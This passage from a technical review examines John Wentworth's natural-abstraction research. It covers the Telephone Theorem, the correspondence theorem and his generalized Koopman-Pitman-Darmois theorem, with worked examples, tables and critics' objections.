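Wentworth concluded that the linear approximation approach was "a nonstarter". That is right for finding abstractions box by box, but his argument does not rule out every use of linear approximations. Physicists calculate Lyapunov exponents by multiplying the linear approximations along a whole path, including the part outside any one box. The exponent can be very informative when the system is also known to stay within a fixed range. In the example, an exponent of one bit per step, combined with the wrapped map staying between 0 and 1, gives exactly the rate of loss in the table. Wentworth acknowledged that a local analysis can show how quickly paths diverge within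 a region, but he needed to know which quantities survive, and a rate of loss does not identify them.

One could also drop the boxes, run a full simulation many times and measure the covariances between distant parts directly, as in the linear network. For the gas in a box, this would fail for a different reason. A molecule is as likely to be moving left as right, so after many collisions its velocity has almost no covariance with any earlier velocity. The total energy still carries over perfectly, but it depends on the squares of the velocities, so it doesn't show up in covariances between velocities. One could add the squares as variables, but only because physicists already know to look for energy. For an unfamiliar system, one would need theory to work out what kind of function to search for.

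David Reber, who commented on the progress report, thought Wentworth had overemphasized chaos. He argued that chaos can arise only when variables feed back on each other, while the linear simulation used a Bayes net, which has no feedback loops. He added that not all useful systems are chaotic, and that some systems, such as linear ones with feedback, fall between linear systems without feedback and chaotic systems. He also noted that the later Telephone Theorem does not depend on chaos.

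Wentworth replied that the chaos argument came before the Telephone Theorem, which applies to chaotic systems but is much more general. In his view, a chaotic system is a Bayes net that repeats the same rule at every time step. Feedback therefore creates no loops in the graph. The wrapped map becomes a chain X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → …, where each arrow points forward in time. A linear system with feedback likewise becomes a linear network with repeated weights, like the two-lane chain, which the original method could already handle. So Wentworth could have tried Reber's middle ground, but it would probably not have taught him much about chaos.

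Reber's other point is harder to dismiss. The linear simulation lost information through ordinary noise, without any chaos. Wentworth's own primer includes an example: someone who learns only whether two coins match can't infer anything about one coin without knowing something about the other. Wentworth had also expected the linear method to work directly on systems with enough friction, and a chair in a room is roughly such a system. The chaos argument did not rule out simulating a stiff, vibrating chair and checking whether the summaries were things like its overall displacement, tilt and slow bending. This would have been a limited test, since a linear model of small vibrations takes the chair's shape as given, but closer to the planned experiment than a random network was. Wentworth does not say whether he considered it.

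### Theory before experiment

Wentworth wrote that he no longer had a promising starting point for experiments or engineering, and that it was "back to glacially slow theorizing". He had expected to hit this obstacle eventually, but not so soon. The dates suggest that he hit it within two months of the linear simulation, because by about mid-June he had already found the result that later became the Telephone Theorem.

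Wentworth had used the linear simulation to find which summaries a particular network had. He now also wanted to know what mathematical form summaries take in general. He looked for an answer in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the behaviour of large numbers of particles, because it already handles chaotic systems successfully. To find the pressure of a gas, a physicist fixes the energy, the volume and the number of particles and assumes she knows nothing else, instead of following molecules around loops.

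Wentworth took two tools from this practice, conserved quantities and exponential-family distributions, and spent the summer trying to generalize both beyond physics. In the AXRP interview, eight months after the progress report, he still said he wanted an iterative loop instead of slow theorizing.

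## The Telephone Theorem

While trying to generalize conserved quantities, Wentworth found what he calls his most exciting result of the six months, published in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021). The name comes from the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player mishears a little, so the last one usually announces nonsense, but the length of the message often survives because players pass it on fairly reliably. Wentworth proposes to model the whole world as a long game of telephone. Over enough steps, information about the start either vanishes or stops being lost. The surviving information is carried by a quantity that each step passes on exactly or with ever smaller error.

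### Layers of air and moments of time

Markov blankets play the part of the whispered messages. Suppose someone wants to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Call the toaster's state M₀, the layer of air around it M₁, the next layer M₂, and so on. Each layer separates everything inside it from everything outside, so M₂ depends on the toaster only through M₁, and M₃ only through M₂. Statisticians call such a sequence a Markov chain and write it M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

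The air gets predictably cooler with distance from the toaster, so someone who knows how heat spreads can correct for the drop, much as one decodes a message. The cooling therefore loses no information. Small random air currents do destroy information, because nobody can correct for them.

The layers can also be successive moments in time. For a box of gas, Wentworth takes each layer to be a snapshot of all the molecules at one moment. The quantities that survive the chaos, such as energy, are the same in every snapshot.

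One reader objected that information can cross a huge distance in a single hop, as when someone looks at a star, or at a century-old photograph of one. Wentworth answered that the light still passes through many layers of mostly empty space, and that the photograph had to survive many years in which it could have faded or been destroyed. It feels like one hop because almost no information is lost at any layer.

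### The proof when nothing is lost

The information that layer n gives about the source is the mutual information I(M₀; Mₙ). It never rises from one layer to the next, because Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. The loss at each step has an exact expression:

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

The right-hand side is what one could still learn about M₀ from Mₙ after already seeing Mₙ₊₁, and that is never less than zero.

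Mutual information with the source never rises along the line and is never negative, so if it starts out finite, it must approach some limit. If M₁ holds 2 bits about M₀, the losses at all later steps add up to at most 2 bits, however long the line is, so the loss per step must shrink towards zero. The limit may be zero, in which case all information about the source is lost in the limit.

Now suppose that at some step the loss is exactly zero. Someone who has seen Mₙ₊₁ then learns nothing more about M₀ by also seeing Mₙ:

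P[M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁]

But Mₙ is a blanket, so someone who has seen Mₙ also learns nothing more from Mₙ₊₁, and the left-hand side equals P[M₀ | Mₙ] as well. It follows that

P[M₀ | Mₙ = a] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = b]

for every pair of values a and b that can occur together. These conditional distributions are called posteriors. Each one lists the probabilities that an observer should give to the possible states of the source after seeing a particular layer.

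The last step is to give the posterior a name. Let fₙ(a) be the whole distribution P[M₀ | Mₙ = a]. The equality above becomes

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

which is a deterministic constraint between neighbouring layers.

Leon Lang, who later co-wrote the review *Natural Abstractions*, worked through this argument in full for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He also checked that fₙ keeps all the information its layer has about the source. Someone who knows only that Mₙ is one of the values leading to posterior p must average the posteriors for those values, and since each of them is p, the average is p too. Lang also proved the converse, that if neighbouring layers share a constraint that keeps everything about the source, information about the source is exactly conserved between them.

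A posterior is unwieldy, but Wentworth notes that any one-to-one relabelling of it can be used instead. For example, if each posterior for the toaster corresponds to its own air temperature, the temperature can replace the posterior.

### Two bits passed down a line

The row of cells from the start of this report illustrates the theorem. Each cell copies its left neighbour's colour exactly and copies its arrow with a 10% chance of flipping it. The first cell holds two bits of information, and the table shows how much of that information remains along the row.

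| Step | Information about the first cell (bits) | Lost at the next step (bits) | Chance the first arrow was up, if this one is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.531 | 0.211 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 1.320 | 0.122 | 0.820 |
| 5 | 1.079 | 0.029 | 0.664 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 0.003 | 0.554 |
| 20 | 1.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.506 |

The information falls towards a limit of one bit, which is carried by the colour. Each cell always has the same colour as the next, which is a deterministic constraint at every step. The arrow has no such constraint, so its bit is gradually lost. At step 5 an observer still has 0.079 bits about the arrow. This is consistent with Wentworth's all-or-nothing claim, which is about the long run and allows in-between amounts of information to persist for a while near the source.

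Even here the posterior is never exactly conserved. Suppose the arrows in cells 10 and 11 are both up. An observer at cell 10 gives a probability of 0.554 that the first arrow was up, and an observer at cell 11 gives 0.543. Cells come in four kinds, so there are four different posteriors. As the arrows become less informative, the four merge in pairs, leaving one for red and one for blue.

### Cutting string

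Wentworth's own example has no exact constraint. Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, and repeat this round after round. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The 2ⁿ strings that exist after n rounds form one layer of the chain.

No function of one generation exactly predicts anything about the next, because every new string has its own error. Yet information about the original survives forever. The average length of a generation equals the average length of the one before plus the average of 2ⁿ fresh errors, and this average error has variance σ²/2ⁿ. The variances add up to

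σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ² · (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ

So generation n as a whole is equivalent to one measurement of the original with an error of σ·√((2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ), which approaches σ from below as n grows.

To put numbers on this, let σ be 1 mm and let the original length vary with a standard deviation of 10 mm.

| Generation | Strings | Typical gap between this average and the last (mm) | Total error (mm) | Information about the original (bits) |
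|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 | 0.94 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.9995 | 3.33 |
| Limit | | 0 | 1 | 3.33 |

Suppose instead that the cutter makes only one new string each time. The errors then accumulate instead of averaging out. After 100 cuts the total error is 10 mm and half a bit remains, and after 10,000 cuts the error is 100 mm and 0.007 bits remain. Redundant copying preserves the information because a growing number of strings carry the same length. Wentworth found the average by working backward through his proof. He suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit is an average of this kind, an idea that later mattered for his general formula.

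### When the losses never quite stop

The string example falls outside the proof above, which assumes a step that loses no information. Wentworth relied on the constraint becoming more and more exact, but he argued this informally. A reader pointed out that information might converge slowly without ever becoming constant, and that the post had no proof or precise statement for this case.

Lawrence Chan supplied both in *Natural Abstractions*. His version covers variables that are discrete or have a probability density. It again takes fₙ to be the posterior and states that fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some limiting variable, meaning that the chance of the two differing by more than any fixed positive amount goes to zero as n grows.

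Chan's proof compares layer n with every later layer at once, because tiny changes between neighbouring posteriors can add up to a large drift, just as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound although its terms shrink. When n is large, little information remains to be lost after layer n, so little is lost between layer n and any later layer. That loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the posteriors at the two layers. When the divergence is small, the probabilities themselves must be close.

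In the row of cells, 0.0083 bits remain to be lost after step 10. By a standard inequality, the posterior can change by at most about 0.054 in probability, on average, from then on. Its actual remaining change, from 0.554 to 0.5, is also 0.054.

In an appendix to their review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the reviewers note that the theorem's phrase "deterministic in the limit" sounds as if the constraint holds more and more often. In fact, the probability that it holds exactly may be zero at every layer. In the strings example, the average of one generation never exactly equals the average of the next, but the chance that they differ by more than a tenth of a millimetre falls from 89% at the first generation to 0.14% at the tenth. Wentworth's August post has a section on this loophole, but the reviewers complain that his summary in the September report omits it and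 describes the constraints as "quantities which are exactly equal between two parts of the system".

### Found, dropped and found again

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth explains how he arrived at the theorem. He started from the idea that chaos wipes out everything except conserved quantities, and wanted a version for systems with genuine randomness, stated in terms of mutual information. He found with a little mathematics that information is perfectly conserved only when a deterministic constraint carries it.

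Then he decided this was a dead end, because he was looking for results about probabilistic systems and this one seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. He spent the next two and a half months mostly on exponential families.

He came back to it while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets. He had already spent days on variations of this diagram, convinced that there was something nontrivial to prove about it. This time he noticed that mutual information falls from each blanket to the next and therefore approaches a limit, where it must stop falling or fall arbitrarily slowly. This was the conservation condition he had abandoned.

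Wentworth had mistakenly treated exact conservation as a special assumption that few noisy systems would meet. Along a chain of Markov blankets, every system approaches it at a distance. A draughty kitchen has no exact constraint between neighbouring layers of air, but any information about the toaster that survives many layers must behave increasingly as if there were one.

### Equations instead of sums

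Wentworth valued the theorem mainly because it gave him something easier to compute. He had explained at the start of the project that finding the distribution of one part of a system given a distant part means summing over every possibility for the parts in between. Finding a deterministic constraint means solving equations, which he says is "not exactly easy, in general, but much more tractable than integrals".

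In the row of cells, one can find the constraint from the rule for copying one cell to the next, without calculating any long-range probabilities. Calculating them directly for the starting cell and the tenth cell after it means summing over 262,144 combinations of the cells between them. A red cell with an up arrow can be followed by a red cell with either arrow, so any exactly conserved function must give both kinds of red cell the same value. The same goes for the blue cells, so colour is the only nontrivial function that the rule preserves.

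The functions fₓ and f_y, with fₓ(X) = f_y(Y), also save storage because they can replace a table with an entry for every combination of distant states. Wentworth calls them "features" because each condenses one chunk of the system into what matters for the other. Physicists already use this method when they describe a gas by its conserved quantities, but only for distance in time, as the gas settles into equilibrium. The theorem extends it to distance in any direction.

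The theorem saves computation only if someone can find a function other than the posterior that satisfies the equation. The proof uses the posterior, and calculating it takes the same enormous sum that Wentworth was trying to avoid. Finding another function was easy for the row of cells, but a layer of air around a toaster has an astronomical number of variables and far more possible functions of them. With the strings, a search for exact constraints would find nothing, and the searcher would need to know in advance that averages are worth trying. Still, checking a guess takes little computation, because one can compare neighbouring layers instead of simulating everything in between, and physics is a source of good guesses.

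### The correspondence theorem

The limit also gave Wentworth a new use for an older result he had written off as a dead end. The result came from asking when a successful new theory must keep something from a successful old one, as special relativity reproduces older mechanics at low speeds.

Suppose two observable quantities X₁ and X₂ are correlated, and scientists have enough data to know their joint distribution perfectly. Any theory that explains the correlation must contain some variable U such that X₁ and X₂ are independent once U is known. Different theories may have different U. Wentworth asked when there is a minimal variable U* that one could derive from the U of every successful theory. He proved that U* exists exactly when X₁ and X₂ obey a deterministic constraint f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and are otherwise independent. U* is then the shared value of f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).

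Suppose two cards each have a colour and an arrow. The colours always match, and a separate coin flip sets the direction of each arrow. Every theory that explains the match must contain the colour in some form, so U* is the colour.

Now suppose the colours match only nine times in ten. U could be X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known, it has nothing left to share with X₂. For the same reason, U could be X₂. So U* would have to be derivable from either card alone. But any combination of colours can now occur, so a red first card and a blue second card would have to lead to the same U*. By the same reasoning, every card leads to the same U*, which therefore has no information about either card and can't explain the correlation between them. The guarantee fails even if the colours mismatch only one time in a million.

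This looked like a severe restriction until the Telephone Theorem showed that long-distance information approaches the deterministic kind. Wentworth concluded that all the natural abstractions in an environment fit into one "global ontology", a single set of concepts, and that each agent's concepts are estimates of some part of it. This is an argument for convergence, the part of the hypothesis about different minds.

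Wentworth took people's intuitions about information as a sign that he was on the right track. People tend to think of information as a set of chunks, each of which a variable either contains or lacks. This view is wrong in general, but it works when variables share exact constraints and are otherwise independent.

The argument for a global ontology has gaps. The correspondence theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the joint distribution, which Wentworth regarded as a serious weakness. It also needs an exact constraint, whereas the Telephone Theorem shows only convergence toward one. Wentworth assumed without proof that approximate constraints would give approximate correspondence. The result also covers only which information a theory contains, not how it represents that information. *Natural Abstractions* illustrates the difference with an encryption-like function that is easy to compute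 but practically impossible to reverse. Its output contains all the information in its input, but an observer with only the output cannot use it. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither could translate.

### Is it a tautology?

One reader of *The Telephone Theorem* reduced it to two claims, in a summary he called uncharitable. The first is that the posterior of M₀ given Mₙ is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is true almost by definition. The second is that these posteriors settle down in the long run, because information cannot keep being lost forever. He found the mathematics close to tautological, but added that tautologies can have interesting structure and that the proof was not trivial to him.

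One reader thought Wentworth wanted to make the stronger claim that the posterior can be replaced with a recognisable quantity, such as a gas's temperature or the length of a message. The reader did not know how to find such quantities in a general system. The reviewers raise the same concern in their appendix. Because the theorem refers to an unspecified function fₙ, readers can easily imagine something compact and interpretable. With the posterior written in place of fₙ, the theorem states only that P[M₀ | Mₙ] and P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁] agree in the limit.

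Another researcher, who had questioned Wentworth about his mathematics, made a related complaint in a review that same month. In his summary, information that lasts for an arbitrarily long time is conserved practically by definition. But the laws of physics don't conserve windows or their widths, and he thought the hard part was weakening the conservation requirement until it fits them. He also objected to Wentworth's statement that the theorems show that human abstractions are estimates of deterministic constraints, because he had expected to be able to trace this claim back to the mathematics and couldn't.

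These critics are right about what the theorem leaves out, but the part they call trivial is useful. Without it, a long-range summary could be any conditional distribution. The theorem narrows the search to functions that neighbouring layers share, which was enough to pick out the colour in the row of cells. Wentworth described the gain as a dramatic narrowing of the mathematical types that abstractions could have. The theorem does not explain why temperature, a single number, can stand in for the posterior in a real kitchen; that explanation has to come from physics.

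### One source and many observers

Wentworth began by defining a good abstraction as a summary of an object that works for everything far away. The theorem instead fixes one source M₀ and summarises the layers around it, a mismatch the same critical reader noticed. Someone who wants to predict many distant things from a nearby object needs to know which of its details can be ignored, and the theorem does not establish that any can.

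Closed blankets partly resolve this. If a layer surrounds the toaster, anything outside depends on the toaster only through that layer. The layer depends on the toaster only through fₙ(Mₙ), so that one summary contains all the information about the toaster available to any observer outside.

The summary that persists is computed from the layer of air and need not be a function of the toaster. In the string example, what persists under the theorem is the average length of a late generation, which is a property of the later strings and differs from the original length by about a millimetre. No detail of the original can be ignored, because every difference in its length shifts the averages, if only slightly.

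The blankets can surround an object in space, follow it through time or cut across a single direction, and each sequence brings its own constraints. In the September report, Wentworth says there are "an awful lot" of possible sequences and lists compressing all the features they generate as an open problem.

### How many constraints?

Abstractability requires the surviving information to fit into a small summary, but the theorem does not limit how much information survives. If each of the 110 wires in a ribbon cable copied its signal perfectly, the cable would have 110 deterministic constraints, and an observer at the far end would need all of them. More generally, the appendix to the review states that the theorem still holds for chains in which all the information survives at infinite distance.

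The frictionless billiard table is an extreme case. Each snapshot of the balls determines every other snapshot, so the conserved quantity is the complete state of the table. Wentworth's account of the gas avoids this by including quantum uncertainty, which chaos quickly amplifies until it swamps the details of the starting state. Even then, physicists know from experience with gases that only energy, volume and the number of molecules are left, because the theorem does not imply it.

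A system can also have many conserved quantities. A row of a million masses with fixed ends, joined by ideal springs, can vibrate in a million independent patterns, and each pattern keeps its own energy forever. Real solids don't conserve these energies separately because their springs are imperfect and outside noise disturbs them. The simulations were supposed to measure how compact the summary is, which depends on the details of the system.

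Wentworth was inconsistent about whether the theorem limits the dimension of the summary. Under the August post, he told a reader he still needed another way to rule out high-dimensional correlations. He hoped to show either that there are few deterministic constraints, or that a large flow of information in one direction leaves little room for flow in others. The reviewers found that elsewhere he cited the theorem as if it guaranteed a fairly low-dimensional summary. In one comment he called abstractability "basically proven", assuming the proofs held up, while admitting that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. The reviewers objected that the claim was entirely about dimension.

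Wentworth conceded the point in March 2023, telling the reviewers that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. Because of intuitions from physics, he had for a while treated deterministic constraints as practically the same thing as low dimension. In hindsight he thought this was arguably not true in general. Abstractability therefore remains what it was after the linear simulation, a plausible claim about our universe that still needs measurements.

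### Finite distances

The reviewers argue that most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances, while the theorem describes an infinite limit. For example, a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has washed it out and it is as irrelevant as the motion of a single atom. They add that information about the gear's speed will certainly not survive until the heat death of the universe. A reader of the August post had already suggested something similar: because someone who walks away from a picture keeps losing details at every scale, it would make more sense to ask how far each piece of information travels than whether it reaches infinity.

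The researcher who had shared the long journey with Wentworth went further, writing that the theorem applies only in the infinite case and that its conclusion is not the limit of sensible statements about finite cases. The first claim is fair to the theorem as Wentworth stated it. The second is too strong, because the proof's method of adding up the information lost at each step also works for finite lines. If the first layer holds 2 bits about the source, at most 20 steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, so almost every step in a line of 1,000 layers must lose less than that. Chan's bound on the change in the posteriors also applies from any finite layer onwards.

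Wentworth had something like this in mind by early 2023. He told the reviewers about an unpublished "new Telephone theorem" that needs no chain of blankets, and their appendix sketches it. The sketch starts with a target variable Y and a large number of other variables that together give information about it. The other variables are removed one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The total loss can't exceed the entropy of Y, the average number of bits needed to describe it. So if Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 other variables, at some step even the worst removal loses no more than 0.01 bits, and any one of the remaining variables can be dropped with almost no loss of information about Y.

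The reviewers call such a stretch a plateau and hypothesize that interesting abstractions are found at plateaus. They also suggest looking for plateaus along ordinary chains, where the information about a gear might hold steady across a room and then drop over a mile. Wentworth agreed that finite distances were the right problem and said he had been working on them for a couple of months. He later admitted that going from infinite to finite distances was harder than he had expected when he wrote the original posts. The counting argument guarantees that plateaus exist, but they could be only one step long, and the argument gives no way to tell in advance whether any will be about the gear.

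## The generalized Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem

The Telephone Theorem does not determine how large a long-range summary can be. Wentworth's other main result of the summer assumes that a small summary exists and derives the form the probabilities must then take. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), published in July, presents this result, which extends a theorem from the 1930s about when a few numbers can stand in for any amount of data.

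### Two numbers for a million samples

Someone estimating the mean μ and variance σ² of a normal distribution from samples needs to keep only the sample mean and sample variance. For example, the samples 2, 4 and 9 have mean 5 and variance 8.67, and so do the samples 1, 6 and 8. Both sets therefore lead to the same conclusions about μ and σ².

A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information the data contain about the unknown quantities. Every estimation problem has one, because the full data set is itself a sufficient statistic. The normal distribution is special because two numbers are enough for any number of samples.

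Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently worked out which distributions have this property. Their theorem applies to samples that are independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects the others. Under some technical conditions, a summary of fixed size exists for any number of samples if and only if the distribution has the exponential-family form

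P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σᵢ g(Xᵢ) ) · Πᵢ h(Xᵢ)

Here X is the whole set of samples and Θ stands for the unknown parameters. The functions f and g each return a short list of numbers, and the dot between them means "multiply matching entries and add". Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the normal distribution, h is 1 and

g(x) = (x, x²)

f(μ, σ²) = (μ/σ², −1/(2σ²))

(Wentworth's post has a stray minus sign on the first entry of f.) The data and the parameters appear together only in the exponent, which equals (μ/σ²)·Σxᵢ − (1/(2σ²))·Σxᵢ². So the sufficient statistic is the pair of sums Σxᵢ and Σxᵢ². These sums are 15 and 101 for both sets of samples above.

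The Cauchy distribution shows what happens without this form. It looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails, and its density at x is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), where θ is the centre. The probability of n samples is then proportional to one divided by

(1 + (x₁ − θ)²) · (1 + (x₂ − θ)²) · … · (1 + (xₙ − θ)²)

This is a polynomial in θ, and its roots determine every sample. Computing the exact probabilities for θ therefore requires all the sample values, but not the order in which they arrived.

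One technical condition of the theorem is that the range of possible data must not depend on the parameter. This matters in practice, and Wentworth left it out until a commenter pointed it out. Suppose samples come from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown θ. If the samples are 2, 4 and 9, all that matters for estimating θ is that it is at least 9 and that there were three samples. The largest sample is a one-number summary for any number of samples, yet these distributions are not an exponential family. The September report lists the uniform distribution among the exponential families, which is wrong when the endpoints are being estimated.

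### Three versions of the theorem

The original theorem is of little use for a chair, whose patches of wood are neither independent nor identically distributed. Wentworth relaxed both conditions. Below, D is how many numbers the summary contains, n is the number of variables, and Θ₀ is an arbitrary reference value of the parameters. All three versions assume continuous variables, so they don't cover cases like the row of red and blue cells.

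The simplest version keeps independence and lets each variable have its own distribution. Wentworth suggests picturing scientists who estimate some physical constants from many different experiments. If a D-number summary exists, then

P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ) ) · Π P[Xᵢ | Θ₀] · Π′ P[Xᵢ | Θ]

The sum and the product Π run over most of the variables. The product Π′ runs over the rest, which Wentworth calls exception variables. Exception variables can depend on Θ in any way, but there can be at most D of them.

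For example, suppose 1,000 instruments measure a length θ with normally distributed errors of known size, and one additional, faulty instrument has Cauchy errors. To estimate θ, one needs only a summary of two numbers, the sum of the 1,000 good readings and the faulty reading. The faulty instrument is the one exception. A second faulty instrument would add a third number to the summary, so a small summary allows only a few exceptions.

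The most general version drops independence. The variables, given Θ, form a Bayes net, and the formula becomes

P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp( f(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(Xᵢ, parents of Xᵢ) ) · Π P[Xᵢ | parents, Θ₀] · Π′ P[Xᵢ | parents, Θ]

Each gᵢ now depends on a variable and its parents. A chain illustrates this. Suppose each variable is a times the previous one plus independent normal noise of variance 1, and a is unknown. If the reference value is a = 0, the formula is

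P[X | a] = exp( a · Σ XₜXₜ₋₁ − (a²/2) · Σ Xₜ₋₁² ) · P[X | a = 0]

So two numbers, the sum of products of neighbours and the sum of squares, contain all the information about a in the chain, however long it is. The variables are far from independent, but each term in the exponent involves at most two neighbouring variables.

The last version returns to independent, identically distributed variables, which removes the exceptions. If D is smaller than n, at least one variable is not an exception, and since the others have the same distribution, they all follow the exponential form. This is slightly stronger than the 1930s theorem, which concerns an endless sequence of samples, because it already applies to three samples with a two-number summary. Wentworth expected other symmetries, such as a chain that follows the same rule at every step, to remove exceptions similarly, but he proved only this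 case.

In the versions with exceptions, a D-number summary guarantees the formula, but the formula guarantees only a summary of up to 2D numbers, consisting of the D entries of the sum and the values of up to D exceptions. A reader asked whether the sum alone might be sufficient, and Wentworth confirmed that in general it isn't.

### Counting the exceptions

In a Bayes net, each of the D original exceptions adds its Markov blanket (its parents, its children and its children's other parents) to the exceptions, along with the children of everything in the blanket. If no variable has more than k others in its blanket, Wentworth bounds the total at fewer than k²D exceptions.

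Take 10,000 variables with a summary of three numbers, arranged like a computer circuit in which each gate has two inputs and its output feeds two other gates. Each of those two gates has one other input, so k = 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. The bound is 6² × 3 = 108, so fewer than 108 variables are exceptions and about 99% must follow the exponential form. The real number is lower still. Counting directly, one gate, its blanket and their children make at most 15 variables, or 45 for three gates. (In a net that branches like a tree, a chunk at the root can have k² + 1 variables, so Wentworth's bound is very slightly too low, but this makes no practical difference.)

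The bound weakens quickly as connections multiply:

| Largest blanket (k) | Bound on exceptions for D = 3 | Share of 10,000 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (a chain) | 12 | 0.12% |
| 6 (the circuit) | 108 | 1.1% |
| 20 | 1,200 | 12% |
| 58 | 10,092 | all of them |

If a single variable touches most of the net, the theorem has no content. Wentworth thought this was acceptable because sparse interactions are everywhere in the physical sciences. But the system also has to be large. In his linear simulation, the neighbourhoods had 109 and 129 nodes and probably three summary variables, and some blankets in a triangulated sheet must contain at least six nodes. The bound is then at least 108, which would exempt almost an entire neighbourhood. The variables in the simulation were Gaussian, so the theorem wasn't needed to find their form, but the example suggests that it becomes informative only for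 chunks of many thousands of variables.

The summary can grow with the data. When a reader asked about summaries that grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, Wentworth answered that the theorem applies whenever the summary is smaller than the data. His example was a set of measurements of a car, such as wheel size, axle length and number of gears. Occasionally a measurement gives a new kind of information and adds a component to the summary, but this happens less often as more measurements are taken. If 10,000 independent measurements needed a summary of 13 numbers, at most 13 of the measurements could be exceptions.

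### From a small summary to an exponential

The proof for independent variables begins with the posterior, as the proof of the Telephone Theorem did. Here it has one entry, P[Θ = θ | X], for each possible value θ. It is a sufficient statistic, and one can calculate it from any other sufficient statistic. So if a D-number summary G(X) exists, there is some function F with

F(G(X)) = the posterior of Θ given X

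The next step is to replace probabilities with log-odds, which compare each θ with the reference value θ₀. By Bayes' rule,

ln( P[θ | X] / P[θ₀ | X] ) = ln( P[X | θ] / P[X | θ₀] ) + ln( P[θ] / P[θ₀] )

The last term is about what one believed before seeing any data, so it doesn't depend on X and one can move it to the left-hand side. Because the variables are independent given Θ, the remaining term on the right splits into a sum:

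F′(G(X)) = Σᵢ ln( P[Xᵢ | θ] / P[Xᵢ | θ₀] )

where F′ is F after these changes. Wentworth calls this an additive summary equation. On the left, all the data pass through D numbers. On the right is a sum of terms that each involve one variable. He proved in a companion post that the equation restricts what the terms can be.

This follows from the slopes of the log-odds. When one variable changes slightly, the log-odds change at some rate for each θ, and the list of these rates is the variable's direction. Because the log-odds depend on the data only through D numbers, at most D of the variables' directions at any one data set are linearly independent. We choose a data set where the number of independent directions is largest, and a group B of at most D variables that have those directions.

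Now freeze the variables in B and let all the others take any value. The directions of the frozen variables stay put, because each depends only on its own variable. No new independent direction can appear, because there were already as many as possible. So every other variable can push the log-odds only along the same few fixed directions, whatever its value. Adding up the nudges gives

ln( P[Xᵢ | θ] / P[Xᵢ | θ₀] ) = U(θ) · gᵢ(Xᵢ) + a term that depends only on θ

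where U(θ) has at most D entries. Taking exponentials of both sides gives the exponential form, with U(θ) as f. The variables in B are the exceptions, since the argument places no limit on their directions when they themselves move.

A small change in x always changes the log-odds by some combination of two fixed curves when the samples are normal, but when they are Cauchy, each value of x gives a curve with a different shape, and no finite set of curves can be combined to produce them all.

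In a Bayes net, the direction of a variable also depends on the other variables in its blanket, so holding the directions of B fixed requires freezing the blankets too. The chunks arise because the argument then gives no information about any term that contains a frozen variable. These terms belong to the frozen variables and their children.

The proof also shows why the condition on the range of the data matters. In the uniform example, a sample above θ has probability zero, which makes the log-odds infinite.

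The step from a product to a sum requires a product. The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* argues that the original theorem assumes too much, because an observer can compress data without any independence, as long as the order of the data doesn't matter for the question. Models of this kind include power laws, whose heavy tails are common in nature.

The objection is correct about the 1930s theorem, and a simple case confirms it. Suppose n variables have the joint density

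P[X | s] ∝ s / (s² + Σ xᵢ²)^((n+1)/2)

where s is an unknown scale. The sum of squares is a one-number summary for any n, yet this isn't an exponential family. Here every variable interacts directly with every other, so the case is also outside Wentworth's sparse version. It shows how much of the work the sparsity condition does. If far-apart parts of the world were all tied directly to one another in this way, small summaries would not imply exponential forms.

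### Squeezing everything into one number

One reader wondered what "dimension" meant in the theorem. Any list of real numbers can be encoded as a single real number without losing information. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.271 and 0.945 gives 0.297415, and taking alternate digits recovers both numbers. The same method works for a million samples. So every data set has a one-number sufficient statistic, and the theorem seems to be false, since it would imply that the Cauchy distribution is an exponential family.

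Wentworth replied that he assumed the functions were differentiable, that is, had well-defined slopes. The assumption was hidden in the companion post, and he thought one could weaken it somewhat. Differentiability rules out the trick because shuffled digits jump. If the first number rises from 0.299 to 0.300 while the second stays at 0.945, the shuffled number goes from 0.299495 to 0.390405. A smooth function of two variables can't assign a different number to every pair, since there are always curves along which it stays constant. The slope argument above uses differentiability when it limits the number of independent directions to D.

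This fully answers the objection, and the assumption also suits Wentworth's purpose. Interleaving the digits of two numbers saves no storage, because the combined number needs as many digits as the two had together. It also doesn't help a distant observer, who gets only three digits of each number if noise lets six digits through. Counting dimensions measures how many quantities one has to record to ordinary precision, except when a function hides one quantity in the distant digits of another.

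### Why Wentworth wanted the theorem

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth starts from the hypothesis that far-apart chunks of the world are independent given some small summaries. The theorem, as he roughly puts it, is that variables that are independent given small summaries follow an exponential-family distribution. The "obvious hypothesis" is therefore that far-apart chunks of the world do too.

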